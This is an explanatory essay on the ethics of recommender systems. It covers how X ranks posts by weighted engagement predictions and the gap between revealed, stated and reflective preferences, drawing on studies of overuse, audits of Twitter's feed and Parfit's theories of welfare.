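# The ethics of recommender systems: should they recommend what users will like, and who decides what is good for the user?

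## How does a recommender system decide what to show?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person from a larger pool. Recommender systems fill social media feeds, choose the next video on YouTube, suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon, and select news stories and job advertisements. A search engine also ranks items, but the user's query limits what can count as an answer. A recommender system usually has no query, so the company behind it has almost complete control over what appears, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* points out.

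Early users of Facebook and Twitter saw little besides posts from the accounts they followed. Resharing came later and let posts spread from one set of followers to the next. Twitter's feed worked almost entirely this way until 2016, when the company began ranking posts by prediction. Here, a chronological feed means one that shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. In a personalised feed, a system selects or orders posts using data about the individual user. TikTok's For You page is the best-known example. Order matters even when a feed contains only followed accounts, because most people never reach the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw 30% of the posts in their feeds.

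### From a pool of posts to a feed

X, formerly Twitter, offers the best view of how a recommender system works because it published large parts of its code in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Platforms differ in the details, and X often changes its system, so the figures below include dates. The process starts when a user opens the feed.

1. The system starts from an enormous pool of posts and cuts it to a shortlist that it can afford to examine closely. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put the shortlist in the 2025 code at some 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. To find suitable posts by strangers, as X (2026) explains in the notes to its code, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

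2. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts containing words the user has muted. In the 2025 code they also dropped anything more than 48 hours old.

3. A model trained on past behaviour estimates, for each remaining post, how likely this user is to take each of a set of actions. The May 2026 notes from X list fifteen. They include liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching a video, lingering over the post, following its author, marking it "not interested", and blocking, muting or reporting. The code that X released in August 2026 has about sixty such predictions, by the count in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the repository.

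4. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, which is a number the company sets, and adds up the results. Actions that express dislike, such as blocking and reporting, carry negative weights. The posts with the highest scores go first.

5. A final reordering adjusts the result. The model scores each post without regard to the others on the shortlist, so nothing up to this point stops one prolific author from filling the screen. In the August 2026 code an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%, and a further step spreads out posts that resemble one another. The system selects 50 posts and shows 35. The surplus covers posts that later safety checks remove.

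The fourth step is the centre of the whole process, and it fits on one line:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Platforms build the score from users' actions because they can count them. A company may want advertising revenue, users who return next month, or contented users, but these goals don't help it choose which of two posts to rank first. It can, however, see immediately whether a user clicks on a post or scrolls past it. Such measured behaviour is called engagement, and it includes clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares.

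The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls engagement a proxy for the higher goals, and different companies have picked different proxies. Facebook has used a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, which it called "Meaningful Social Interactions". YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012, then switched to expected watch time because its pages were full of clickbait thumbnails. Watch time is a quantity rather than a probability, but it can be added to the same sum by multiplying the predicted number of seconds by a weight per second. Netflix first predicted how many stars out of five a viewer would give a film, and offered a million-dollar prize for better predictions, before it turned to a more complex method.

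### Why the weights are a value judgement

Suppose the model is scoring two posts for a user. Post A is a friend's clear account of how to appeal against a parking fine, and Post B is a stranger's provocative post about a football club. The model predicts a 0.10 chance that the user will like A and a 0.01 chance that they will comment on it. For B, it predicts a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a comment. The company gives likes a weight of 1 and comments a weight of 5. Suppose it then adds a prediction of whether the user would answer yes to the survey question "Was this worth my time?" and gives that prediction a weight of 1.

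| | P(like) | P(comment) | Score from likes and comments | P("worth my time") | Score with the survey added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.2 | 0.49 |

B ranks first when only likes and comments count, but including the survey puts A first. Without the survey, B ranks first whenever a comment is worth more than 1.5 likes. If comments have a weight of 5, A ranks first whenever the survey answer has a weight above 0.35. The order changes with the weights even though the predictions about the user stay the same. A more accurate model would improve those predictions but would not determine how many likes a comment is worth, so the choice of weights is a judgement about what the feed should favour.

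Some of the difference between real weights reflects how common each action is. X left the working values out of its 2025 code, where all thirty weights default to zero, but published them in August 2026, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. A like then had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. Each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will take that action, and the number of likes or reports the post has already received does not enter the formula. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that readers of the code were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. X gives reports a large weight partly because people report posts so rarely that the predicted probability would otherwise barely affect the sum.

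Even after scaling the predictions, a company must choose how much a predicted reply should count relative to a predicted like. It can run experiments and keep the weights that bring the most return visits, but choosing return visits as the goal is itself a judgement.

X has had to revisit one such choice, the weight it gives to predicted replies. A system that rewards predicted replies will favour posts that provoke angry ones. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) includes an August 2026 post in which Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to users seeing ragebait. He said the company had therefore raised the weight of replies for friends' posts the month before. The published code adds a bonus of 15 to the usual 5 for original posts by people the user follows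 who also follow the user. Bier claimed that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, but Engadget's reporter doubted this on the basis of a single feed.

The weights keep changing. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, who reads each release, the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 by December 2026, and the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72.

A recommender system can also put weights on values instead of actions. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label posts for nineteen basic human values from the psychologist Schwartz's theory, including novelty, achievement and caring. They let X users set a weight on each value and reordered the users' feeds to match. Across 188 reordered feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to the engagement order, with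 an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues argue that the engagement order is not neutral either, because in practice it favours short-term, individualistic values such as enjoyment and novelty.

### Signals, and four meanings of "what users like"

A company learns different things about the user from different inputs to a score. Behavioural signals record what the user does, such as clicking, pausing, commenting or watching a video for a certain number of seconds. Explicit signals are what the user deliberately tells the system about their preferences, such as a star rating, a survey answer, a muted word or a tap on "not interested". A like falls between the two, because it is deliberate but often meant for the friend who posted. Platforms count likes as engagement, along with comments and shares.

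A system can collect behavioural signals on every post, but few people fill in surveys. It can learn from the answers it does get to predict what everyone else would have said. A figure like the 0.6 for post A would be one of these predictions.

The distinction matters most for signals that users give without meaning to. When Twitter published its formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the fact that it did not appear to predict how long users would linger on a post, arguing that people cannot help staring at trashy posts they would never choose to share. It also approved of the heavy weight on predicted negative feedback, because this let users improve their feeds by telling the system what they did not want. X has since added lingering to the formula. The August 2026 weights add 0.004 for each second the model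 predicts a user will spend on a post, so 125 predicted seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty.

Behind the two kinds of signal lies an ambiguity in the idea of showing people "what they like". Imagine a nurse who opens a video app after a late shift and watches forty minutes of strangers quarrelling. In the app's settings she has asked for cooking videos. If she thought it over, she would say that she wants to keep up her Spanish and would be glad of an app that helped. What would do her most good that night may be to put the phone down and sleep. Each of these gives a different answer to the question of what she likes:

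- Her revealed preference is what an observer would infer that she wants from what she does. It points to the quarrels.
- Her stated preference is what she says she wants, in a survey, a setting or a request. It points to the cooking.
- Her reflective preference is what she wants to want, or would want after informed thought. It points to the Spanish.
- Her welfare is how well her life goes for her, and it may call for sleep, whatever she does, says or would endorse.

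When all four agree, predicting clicks does no harm, but in practice they sometimes differ. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users, which found that posts that conflicted with a user's stated values were more likely to be selected for the ranked feed than posts that matched them.

A score based on clicks and comments is meant to capture revealed preference. Adding a survey brings in stated preference, and asking users afterwards whether something was "worth my time" may capture a little of what they would endorse on reflection. None of the fifteen actions on X's list measures this, or whether the user's life is going better. A platform that cares about either has to choose something it can measure and argue that the measure tracks the real aim. For welfare, that argument depends on what makes a life go well, which philosophers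 dispute.

### Who has a stake

Several parties besides the user have an interest in the weights. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent the attention they can sell, so feeds serve advertisers first and users second. Advertisers also care what appears next to their advertisements, and X's code can reorder ordinary posts after the ranking so that each advertisement sits beside suitable posts. Creators, who make the posts and videos, can lose their audience overnight when a platform ranks their kind of work lower. Feeds also affect the rest of society, including people who never open the app. For instance, American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. Where these interests conflict, any set of weights favours some parties over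 others, even if nobody at the company has discussed which ones to favour.

The first systematic review of the ethics of recommender systems, published in 2020, sorted the literature into six areas of concern. Inappropriate content means recommendations that offend a user's values or a culture's norms. Privacy is at risk when a company collects and stores data, and also when its system profiles a person from the behaviour of similar people. Autonomy and personal identity covers nudging, attempts to "addict" users, and the sorting of people into categories in which they would not recognise themselves. Opacity means that users cannot learn why they see what they see. Fairness covers recommendations that reproduce social biases, and social effects include filter bubbles (feeds that shut out opposing views) and the manipulation of public debate by small, active groups. The review also classified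 each problem by whether it lowers someone's utility or violates someone's rights, and by whether the harm is immediate or a future risk. It classed threats to autonomy as immediate violations of rights, and privacy problems mainly as exposure to the risk of such violations. Most of the work it covered judged recommendations from the recipient's standpoint, and the review identified the neglect of creators, other providers and society at large as the main gap in the field.

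## Do clicks and watch time show what people want?

Platforms rank by predicted behaviour partly because they can count it. There is also a serious argument that behaviour is better evidence of what people want than anything they say. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices. If someone chooses one of two available things, that is some reason to think they preferred it, and a feed offers its users hundreds of such choices a day.

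Every scroll adds to the record of a user's behaviour, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that surveys yield orders of magnitude less data. Behaviour is also hard to fake because it takes time. Someone who watches videos for forty minutes gives up whatever else they could have done, whereas ticking a box to ask for more science programmes takes a moment. A user who wants to seem cultured can quickly claim in a survey to love opera, but would have to sit through whole operas to give the same impression through watch time.

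There is some evidence that ranking by behaviour benefits users. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues found that personalised rankings brought consumers substantial gains over a single bestseller ranking, though some people gained much more than others. The experiment measured gains in consumer surplus (roughly, what a thing is worth to people beyond what they pay for it). Economists usually infer this from choices too, so the result can't settle whether choices are good evidence of what people want.

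The argument's weak step is inferring what people want from how they spend their time. That inference holds only if they first considered whether the activity was worth the time. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who looks only at the empty bowl will refill it in either case.

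### The two-minds model

To see what happens when a platform is in the host's position, Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two selves. The reflective self thinks ahead, and the impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. (They call these "system 2" and "system 1".) The user sees one item after another, and four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the mean value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
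- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with the time that one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants to go on. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the "moreishness" of the content.

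A session then has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough. The chance of that is 1 − q after each item, so the phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, just as rolling a six takes six throws on average. Each item adds v and subtracts W, so the phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q).

In the second phase the user would like to leave, but can do so only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. There is a chance p of one unwanted item, p² of a second, p³ of a third and so on, and these add up to p/(1 − p). Each unwanted item brings nothing and still costs W. Putting the phases together gives:

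expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It foresees the unwanted items and stays away if the expected utility is negative.

Take W = 1, q = 0.9 and v = 1.5. The user wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each, which makes 5 in total. Now let the content become more moreish while everything else stays the same:

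| p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (the user has quit) |

To a platform that cares only about its users' good but measures it by session length, each step down the table looks like an improvement until the user abruptly stops using the platform. The result does not depend on a special choice of numbers, because Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, sessions are longest at the value of p that gives the user a utility of exactly zero.

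The platform could not notice this sooner from session lengths. Suppose it had instead found content that held the reflective self's interest for longer, raising q from 0.9 to 14/15 with p still at 0. Sessions would again grow from 10 items to 15, but utility would rise from 5 to 7.5. An average of 15 items is therefore compatible with a utility of either 7.5 or 0. Running more experiments would only give a more precise estimate of the average session length.

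Moreish content can also be good for people, because what hooks the impulsive self is often more enjoyable for the reflective self too. Suppose that every 0.1 added to p also adds 0.1 to v, with the other numbers as before. The user's utility then peaks at 9.7, when p is about 0.68 and sessions last about 12 items. This is nearly twice the utility they would get with no moreishness. A platform that maximises session length would raise p to about 0.93, where sessions last 24 items and utility has fallen back to zero. So engagement and utility rise together up to a point, after which engagement keeps rising while utility falls. The platform doesn't know where that point is.

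Engagement can be misleading even when the impulsive self plays no part. A long series of instructional videos keeps people watching when one short video would have taught them what they came to learn. In the model, the series has a higher q but a lower v. But Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if no item is very moreish and all items have about the same value. How far a platform can trust watch time therefore depends on its content.

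### What the model assumes

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform cares only about its users' good, to show that the problem would remain even then. Real companies also want advertising revenue, which would add to the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the preferences people have on reflection as their real ones, which is a moral assumption as much as a psychological one.

The model's more important simplifications are that items arrive independently of one another, the platform does not adapt the feed during a session, and using the app today does not change how much the user wants it tomorrow. The model also assumes that users can predict how a visit will go on average. If people underestimate how strongly the content will make them want more, they will keep coming back after their utility has fallen below zero, and the platform won't see the sudden exit that would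 have warned it of the problem.

Real platforms also have more data than session lengths, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to use it. A platform can survey a few people after their sessions to check whether changes that lengthen sessions also make people more satisfied. It can watch for changes that drive some people away while those who stay spend longer. It can also insert a break and see who leaves, since users who still want the content will carry on and those who were merely hooked get a chance to stop. Turning on autoplay would be a similar test. If viewing of celebrity gossip jumps and viewing of science videos barely changes, the gossip is probably the more moreish of the two. But to interpret any of these tests, the platform needs some prior idea of how the survey, break or autoplay affects people, which it can't get from behavioural data alone.

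### An audit of Twitter

The model describes a problem that a feed could have, but doesn't show that real feeds have it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared a real feed with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online panel. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked for each person, and at the same time the researchers collected the first ten from that person's chronological feed.

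Participants then rated all these tweets in random order, with the two feeds mixed. For each tweet, they judged which emotions the author was expressing and said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also said how it made them feel about people on their own political side (their in-group) and on the other side (their out-group).

Earlier studies had found that angry posts get more engagement, but this might only mean that people choose to follow angry accounts. In this study, the chronological feed already reflects those choices, so they can't by themselves explain a difference between the feeds. The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely the ratings vary within the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small difference and 0.5 SD is a medium one.

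| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about their out-group | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's feelings about their in-group | +0.08 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
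| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

These results give some support to behavioural ranking. Across all tweets, participants preferred the ones Twitter's algorithm had picked, though by a very small margin, and the ranked feed made them a little happier as well as angrier. For political tweets, however, they preferred the chronological selection. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. A company that looked only at time spent would have counted the ranking as a clear success and missed users' preference on political tweets.

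Participants rated the emotions of the tweets' authors and may have misread them, but the researchers got similar results when they repeated this part of the analysis with labels from the language model GPT-4. The audit also covers a single moment, and people who rate twenty tweets one by one are not using Twitter as they normally would. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the data and report that 76.7% of the participants leaned left. They also found signs that February 2023, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, was an unusual month. In a politically balanced subset of 376 participants, Musk's account appeared in 179 of the ranked feeds but only 94 of the chronological ones. Accounts that he replied to or retweeted gained visibility, as did accounts that posted more agitating material. Some of the audit's results may therefore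 be specific to Twitter under Musk and not apply to engagement ranking in general.

The ranking system has also changed since then. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the code that X released in January 2026 replaced hand-written rules with a model based on Grok, the language model of X's parent company. X still ranks posts by predicted actions, so the question remains, but the effect sizes from 2023 may not hold today. The newer study of 715 X users described earlier suggests that the feed still conflicts with users' stated values.

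### How much use do people regret?

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested whether people spend more time on a platform than they want to, which an audit of posts can't show. The test was based on the idea that if people already use their phones exactly as much as they want, a tool that lets them lock themselves out tomorrow is worth nothing to them.

In a 2020 experiment, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set themselves daily limits, which took effect the next day and which most of them could not immediately override. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78% set limits that constrained their use and still had them in the last weeks of the experiment. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On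 average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the limit-setting tool.

A second random draw decided who would be paid $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group during those weeks, 19 minutes less in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three after that. Use is therefore partly a habit, in that each hour today makes another hour tomorrow more likely. The two-minds model leaves this out. Habits are not bad in themselves, but they multiply the effect of weak self-control. Allcott and colleagues included both habit and self-control problems in an economic model, and estimated that people would use these apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31% less, if they had no self-control problems.

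An overuse share of 31% is far too high for a platform to treat watch time as a straightforward record of what people want, but people would still choose more than two-thirds of their use in advance. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, puts the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year for all American users of social media. Estimates of the consumer surplus from a single platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, so people can overuse a platform and still be much better off with it than without it.

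The effect also varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A platform that discounted everyone's watch time by a third would misjudge most of its users.

These estimates call for caution because the experiment took place early in the pandemic and before short videos had spread to every platform. Participants were volunteers, and the surveys walked them through setting their limits, which probably raised the effect. The 31% figure also depends on the economic model's assumptions, though most of the alternatives Allcott and colleagues tried gave larger figures. More important for recommender systems, the experiment measured time on whole apps, and someone who limits Instagram to half an hour may have no complaint about the order of the posts.

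Participants' forecasts also help show whether people can protect themselves by staying away from the apps. Participants underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even just after being reminded of their recent use. This small error suggests that the two-minds model's assumption that people can foresee how much they will use an app is roughly correct.

Even when self-control is not a problem, people's use of a platform may not show what they want. The 2026 brief cites research by Bursztyn and colleagues on people who stay on a platform because everyone else is there. Some of them would prefer that the platform did not exist, but it makes sense for each of them to keep using it, since leaving means missing out. Their behaviour looks the same as that of people who are enthusiastic about the platform.

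Other researchers have asked how people feel when they stop using a platform. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, in the weeks before the 2020 US election. The researchers paid about a quarter of the participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They paid the others $25 to stay off for the first week only, so that everyone deactivated their account. At the end, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

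Those who left Facebook for the full six weeks scored 0.060 SD better on an index of the three answers. For Instagram the gain was 0.041 SD, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Both effects are small next to the average psychological intervention, which improves emotional state by 0.27 SD according to a review the researchers use for comparison.

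These results make it hard to argue that people use Facebook heavily because it makes them happy. But the gains from leaving are also too small to suggest that it makes the typical user miserable, and there may be more to a good life than how people feel. Participants spent most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, on other phone apps. The experiments therefore mainly compare these two platforms with other apps rather than with life offline. They also include only people who would leave for $25 a week, which probably excludes those who value the platforms most.

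### Can platforms simply ask?

Like behaviour, what people say they want can mislead, because people order films that suit the person they would like to be. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) recall that the first DVD one of them ordered from Netflix was *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, which was returned unwatched four months later. They also cite a study of the rental service Quickflix, whose customers did not watch films in the order they had requested them.

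Anwar and colleagues turn this into a model. Every item has some enrichment, meaning its real value to the user, and some temptation, meaning its pull at the moment of choice. Users choose by a weighted mixture of the two, and there is always something else they could be doing. Suppose that someone gives enrichment 40% of the weight and temptation 60%:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Pull on the user |
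|---|---|---|---|
| Long classic film | 10 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Scrolling in another app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Good documentary | 6 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Gossip clip | 2 | 9 | 6.2 |

If the platform recommends the film because the user ideally wants to watch it, the user will scroll somewhere else instead and get an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the documentary, the user will watch it and get 6. If it puts the gossip clip next to the documentary, the user will pick the clip and get 2. The best recommendation therefore depends on what else is within reach. The user did eventually watch the film, on a 15-hour flight. For a student with an exam the next day, the best recommendation may be nothing at all. In simulations and on a public set of film ratings, this approach beat both a system that relied on users' choices and one that recommended whatever was most enriching. It suits services where people pick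 what to watch, such as YouTube and Netflix, better than feeds of short posts that people take in as soon as they appear.

Even a rating given afterwards is an imperfect measure of enrichment. Anwar and colleagues allow for temptation to influence ratings too, and assume only that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. This assumption seems plausible, but their method depends on it.

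The wish to look good also distorts what people say they want. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 young American adults who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. To discourage flattering answers, the researchers asked them to design a feed for an invented person rather than themselves. Participants put accuracy and diversity first, and judged the resulting feeds better and more satisfying than one built to maximise engagement. Designing for someone else may well have made them more candid, but they didn't have to use the feeds, so the study can't show that people would read them. It also can't show how common the gap between stated preferences and behaviour is, because the researchers deliberately excluded the four people who had no such gap.

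Politics raises a different problem, because people may sincerely want to hear only from their own side. Milli and colleagues took the twenty or so tweets each participant had rated and built a third feed from the ten the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked feed, and it made readers happier. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It was less hostile because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, while the share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

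This complicates the idea that people are tribal on impulse and fair-minded on reflection. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Perhaps people regret favouring their own race or religion but not their own political side. But the tweets came from a pool of only twenty, about half of them picked by engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and the tilt towards the reader's own side disappeared.

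Some signals avoid the worst faults of both clicks and surveys, because people send them deliberately and give something up to do so. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) shows why this could matter by extending the two-minds model to users who try to train the algorithm. In the extended model, the reflective self decides whether to open an item, the impulsive self decides how long to stay, and the algorithm shows whatever brings the most viewing time. Suppose a user stays for 40 minutes on average when she opens a video of strangers quarrelling, and for 10 when she opens a cooking video. Even if she opens every cooking video, the quarrels will bring more viewing time unless she turns down more than three in four of them. Each time she turns one down, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so only a user who looks far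 enough ahead will do it.

Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little extra effort, such as a click that does nothing else for the user, can greatly reduce how far ahead she needs to look. This changes the earlier argument for trusting behaviour because it takes time or effort. Forty minutes of viewing takes far more time than one click, but the click is better evidence of what she wants because she decided on reflection to make the effort.

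Time limits are similar, since people set them in advance and give something up by doing so. But they reach only people who know they have a problem and want to address it. Allcott and colleagues' 2026 brief notes that most major platforms and phones already offer such limits, but few people use them, partly because they are buried in settings menus. In the experiment, where a survey took people through the steps, 89% used them.

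## What would it mean for a recommendation to be good for the user?

A platform that wants to serve its users' welfare has to know what clicks, ratings and time limits are evidence of, as well as how good that evidence is. Khosrowi and Beck argue in *Like It or Not* (2026) that research on recommender systems has no coherent answer to the first question. Researchers usually justify these systems by saying that the systems estimate what users prefer and recommend it. This justification assumes that people are better off when their preferences are satisfied. Khosrowi and Beck trace that assumption to economic theories that psychologists and philosophers have since undermined.

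In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) sorted the possible answers into three kinds. A life might go best for someone when it is happiest, when it best fulfils their desires, or when it contains certain things that are good for people whether they want them or not.

The nurse with the video app can serve as a test case. One morning she comes home from a night shift, meaning to watch for 20 minutes before bed, and watches for 90. She enjoys most of it but regrets it the next day.

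### Pleasure

Hedonists hold that welfare consists only of the balance of pleasure over pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. So a hedonist would add up the nurse's enjoyment and subtract the unpleasantness caused by her lost sleep. Suppose she enjoyed 50 of the 70 extra minutes, at 2 points a minute, and found the other 20 dull, at 0, for a total of 100 points. If tiredness then lowers her mood by a quarter of a point a minute for eight waking hours, she loses 120 points, and the feed should have stopped at minute 20. If it lowers her mood by a fifth of a point a minute, she loses 96, and the extra time leaves her 4 points better off. A hedonist would count her regret only as another unpleasant feeling.

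To follow this theory, a system would need information about how she felt throughout the next day and how she would have felt after more sleep, but the app records neither. In the experiments on leaving Facebook, researchers paid people to leave and asked them about three feelings at the end of several weeks, which is far too coarse a measure to judge one session.

Robert Nozick objected to hedonism by imagining a machine that gives people whatever experiences they would most enjoy, without their knowing that none of it is real. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, so they seem to care about more than how their lives feel. A feed could deceive people in a similar way on a small scale. If the quarrelling strangers the nurse follows are actors, a hedonist must say that she has lost nothing as long as she never finds out and enjoys the quarrels just as much. Hedonists can reply that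 our distaste for the machine is a useful habit, because people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism because of this case alone.

Bentham's sum also has the awkward result that, if an oyster feels some very faint pleasure, a long enough oyster life is better than eighty good human years. By the same arithmetic, enough mildly pleasant clips are better than almost anything. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are higher in quality, and that people who know both kinds can judge between them. A platform could poll such people. But if quality counts separately from how pleasant something is, pleasure is not the only thing that matters.

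### Desires, and desires about desires

The machine is less of a problem for desire theories, because someone who wants to write a great novel doesn't get what she wants by hallucinating that she wrote one. These theories also suited economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and could treat choices as a record of desires. If all that counts is what the nurse wants at each moment, the feed served her perfectly, because she wanted the next clip at minute 20 and every minute after. To serve her this way, the system would need little more than a log of what she watched.

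But welfare concerns a whole life, so a more plausible version counts desires across all of it. The obvious method is to add the strengths of the fulfilled desires and subtract the strengths of the frustrated ones. Say the nurse watches 70 more one-minute clips and wants each with a strength of 1, while her wish to be asleep has a strength of 20. The total is 70 − 20 = 50 in favour of watching.

Parfit uses an imaginary drug to argue against judging what is good for someone by adding up their fulfilled desires, weighted by strength. The drug gives you no pleasure, but you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you have a free supply for life. You would rather not be an addict. But the morning desires are stronger than that preference and you fulfil every one of them, so the sum implies that whoever first injected you benefited you. Parfit finds this implausible.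 By the same measure, a feed that keeps creating small cravings and satisfying them would benefit its users.

Leaving out every desire that a person would prefer not to have would exclude too much. Someone in great pain wants very much not to be in that state and would also prefer not to have that desire, so this rule would imply that the pain is not bad for them. Parfit thinks it is better to count only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The nurse's view of how her mornings after night shifts should go is a global preference. She formed it knowing that she would want the next clip, so that wish doesn't count again. If she still holds this view, the feed should have helped her stop at minute 20.

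A system that followed global preferences would have to ask users about stretches of their lives instead of individual clips. Asking only whether they were glad afterwards wouldn't show which option was better. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, when he would be glad of whichever he chose. If being glad proved that an option was better, each evening would be better than the other, so what matters is how glad he would be in each case. A platform would therefore have to compare how glad users were after sessions that ended at 20 minutes with how glad similar users were after sessions that ran longer.

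The nurse may also have desires about her own desires. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article, quoted in notes from a Pomona College philosophy course, describes an unwilling addict who wants the drug but does not want to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt calls someone who has no such second-order desires a "wanton". He was writing about free will, but *Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* (2023) applies the distinction to feeds and argues that feeds may leave users no room to consider which desires they want to have.

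If welfare depends on second-order desires, whether the feed was good for the nurse depends on her attitude at minute 20. If she wanted the next clip but wished she didn't, the feed served a desire she disowned. If she felt she had earned a lazy morning, it served her well and the regret came later. Her viewing history looks the same in both cases, so the system would have to interrupt her and ask. Even then, her answer might come from guilt. A nurse brought up to think of all rest as laziness may wish she never wanted entertainment, and it is not obvious that following that wish would be good for her.

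### Ideal advisers and objective lists

People can form global and second-order desires in ignorance, just as they can ordinary ones. The nurse may not know how badly she copes without sleep, or that another way of winding down would suit her better. We could instead count what she would want if she knew everything relevant. But Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of a labourer who, if he had learned mathematics and felt the joy of proving theorems, might want to spend his time on hard problems. That desire is little guide to what is good for him as he is.

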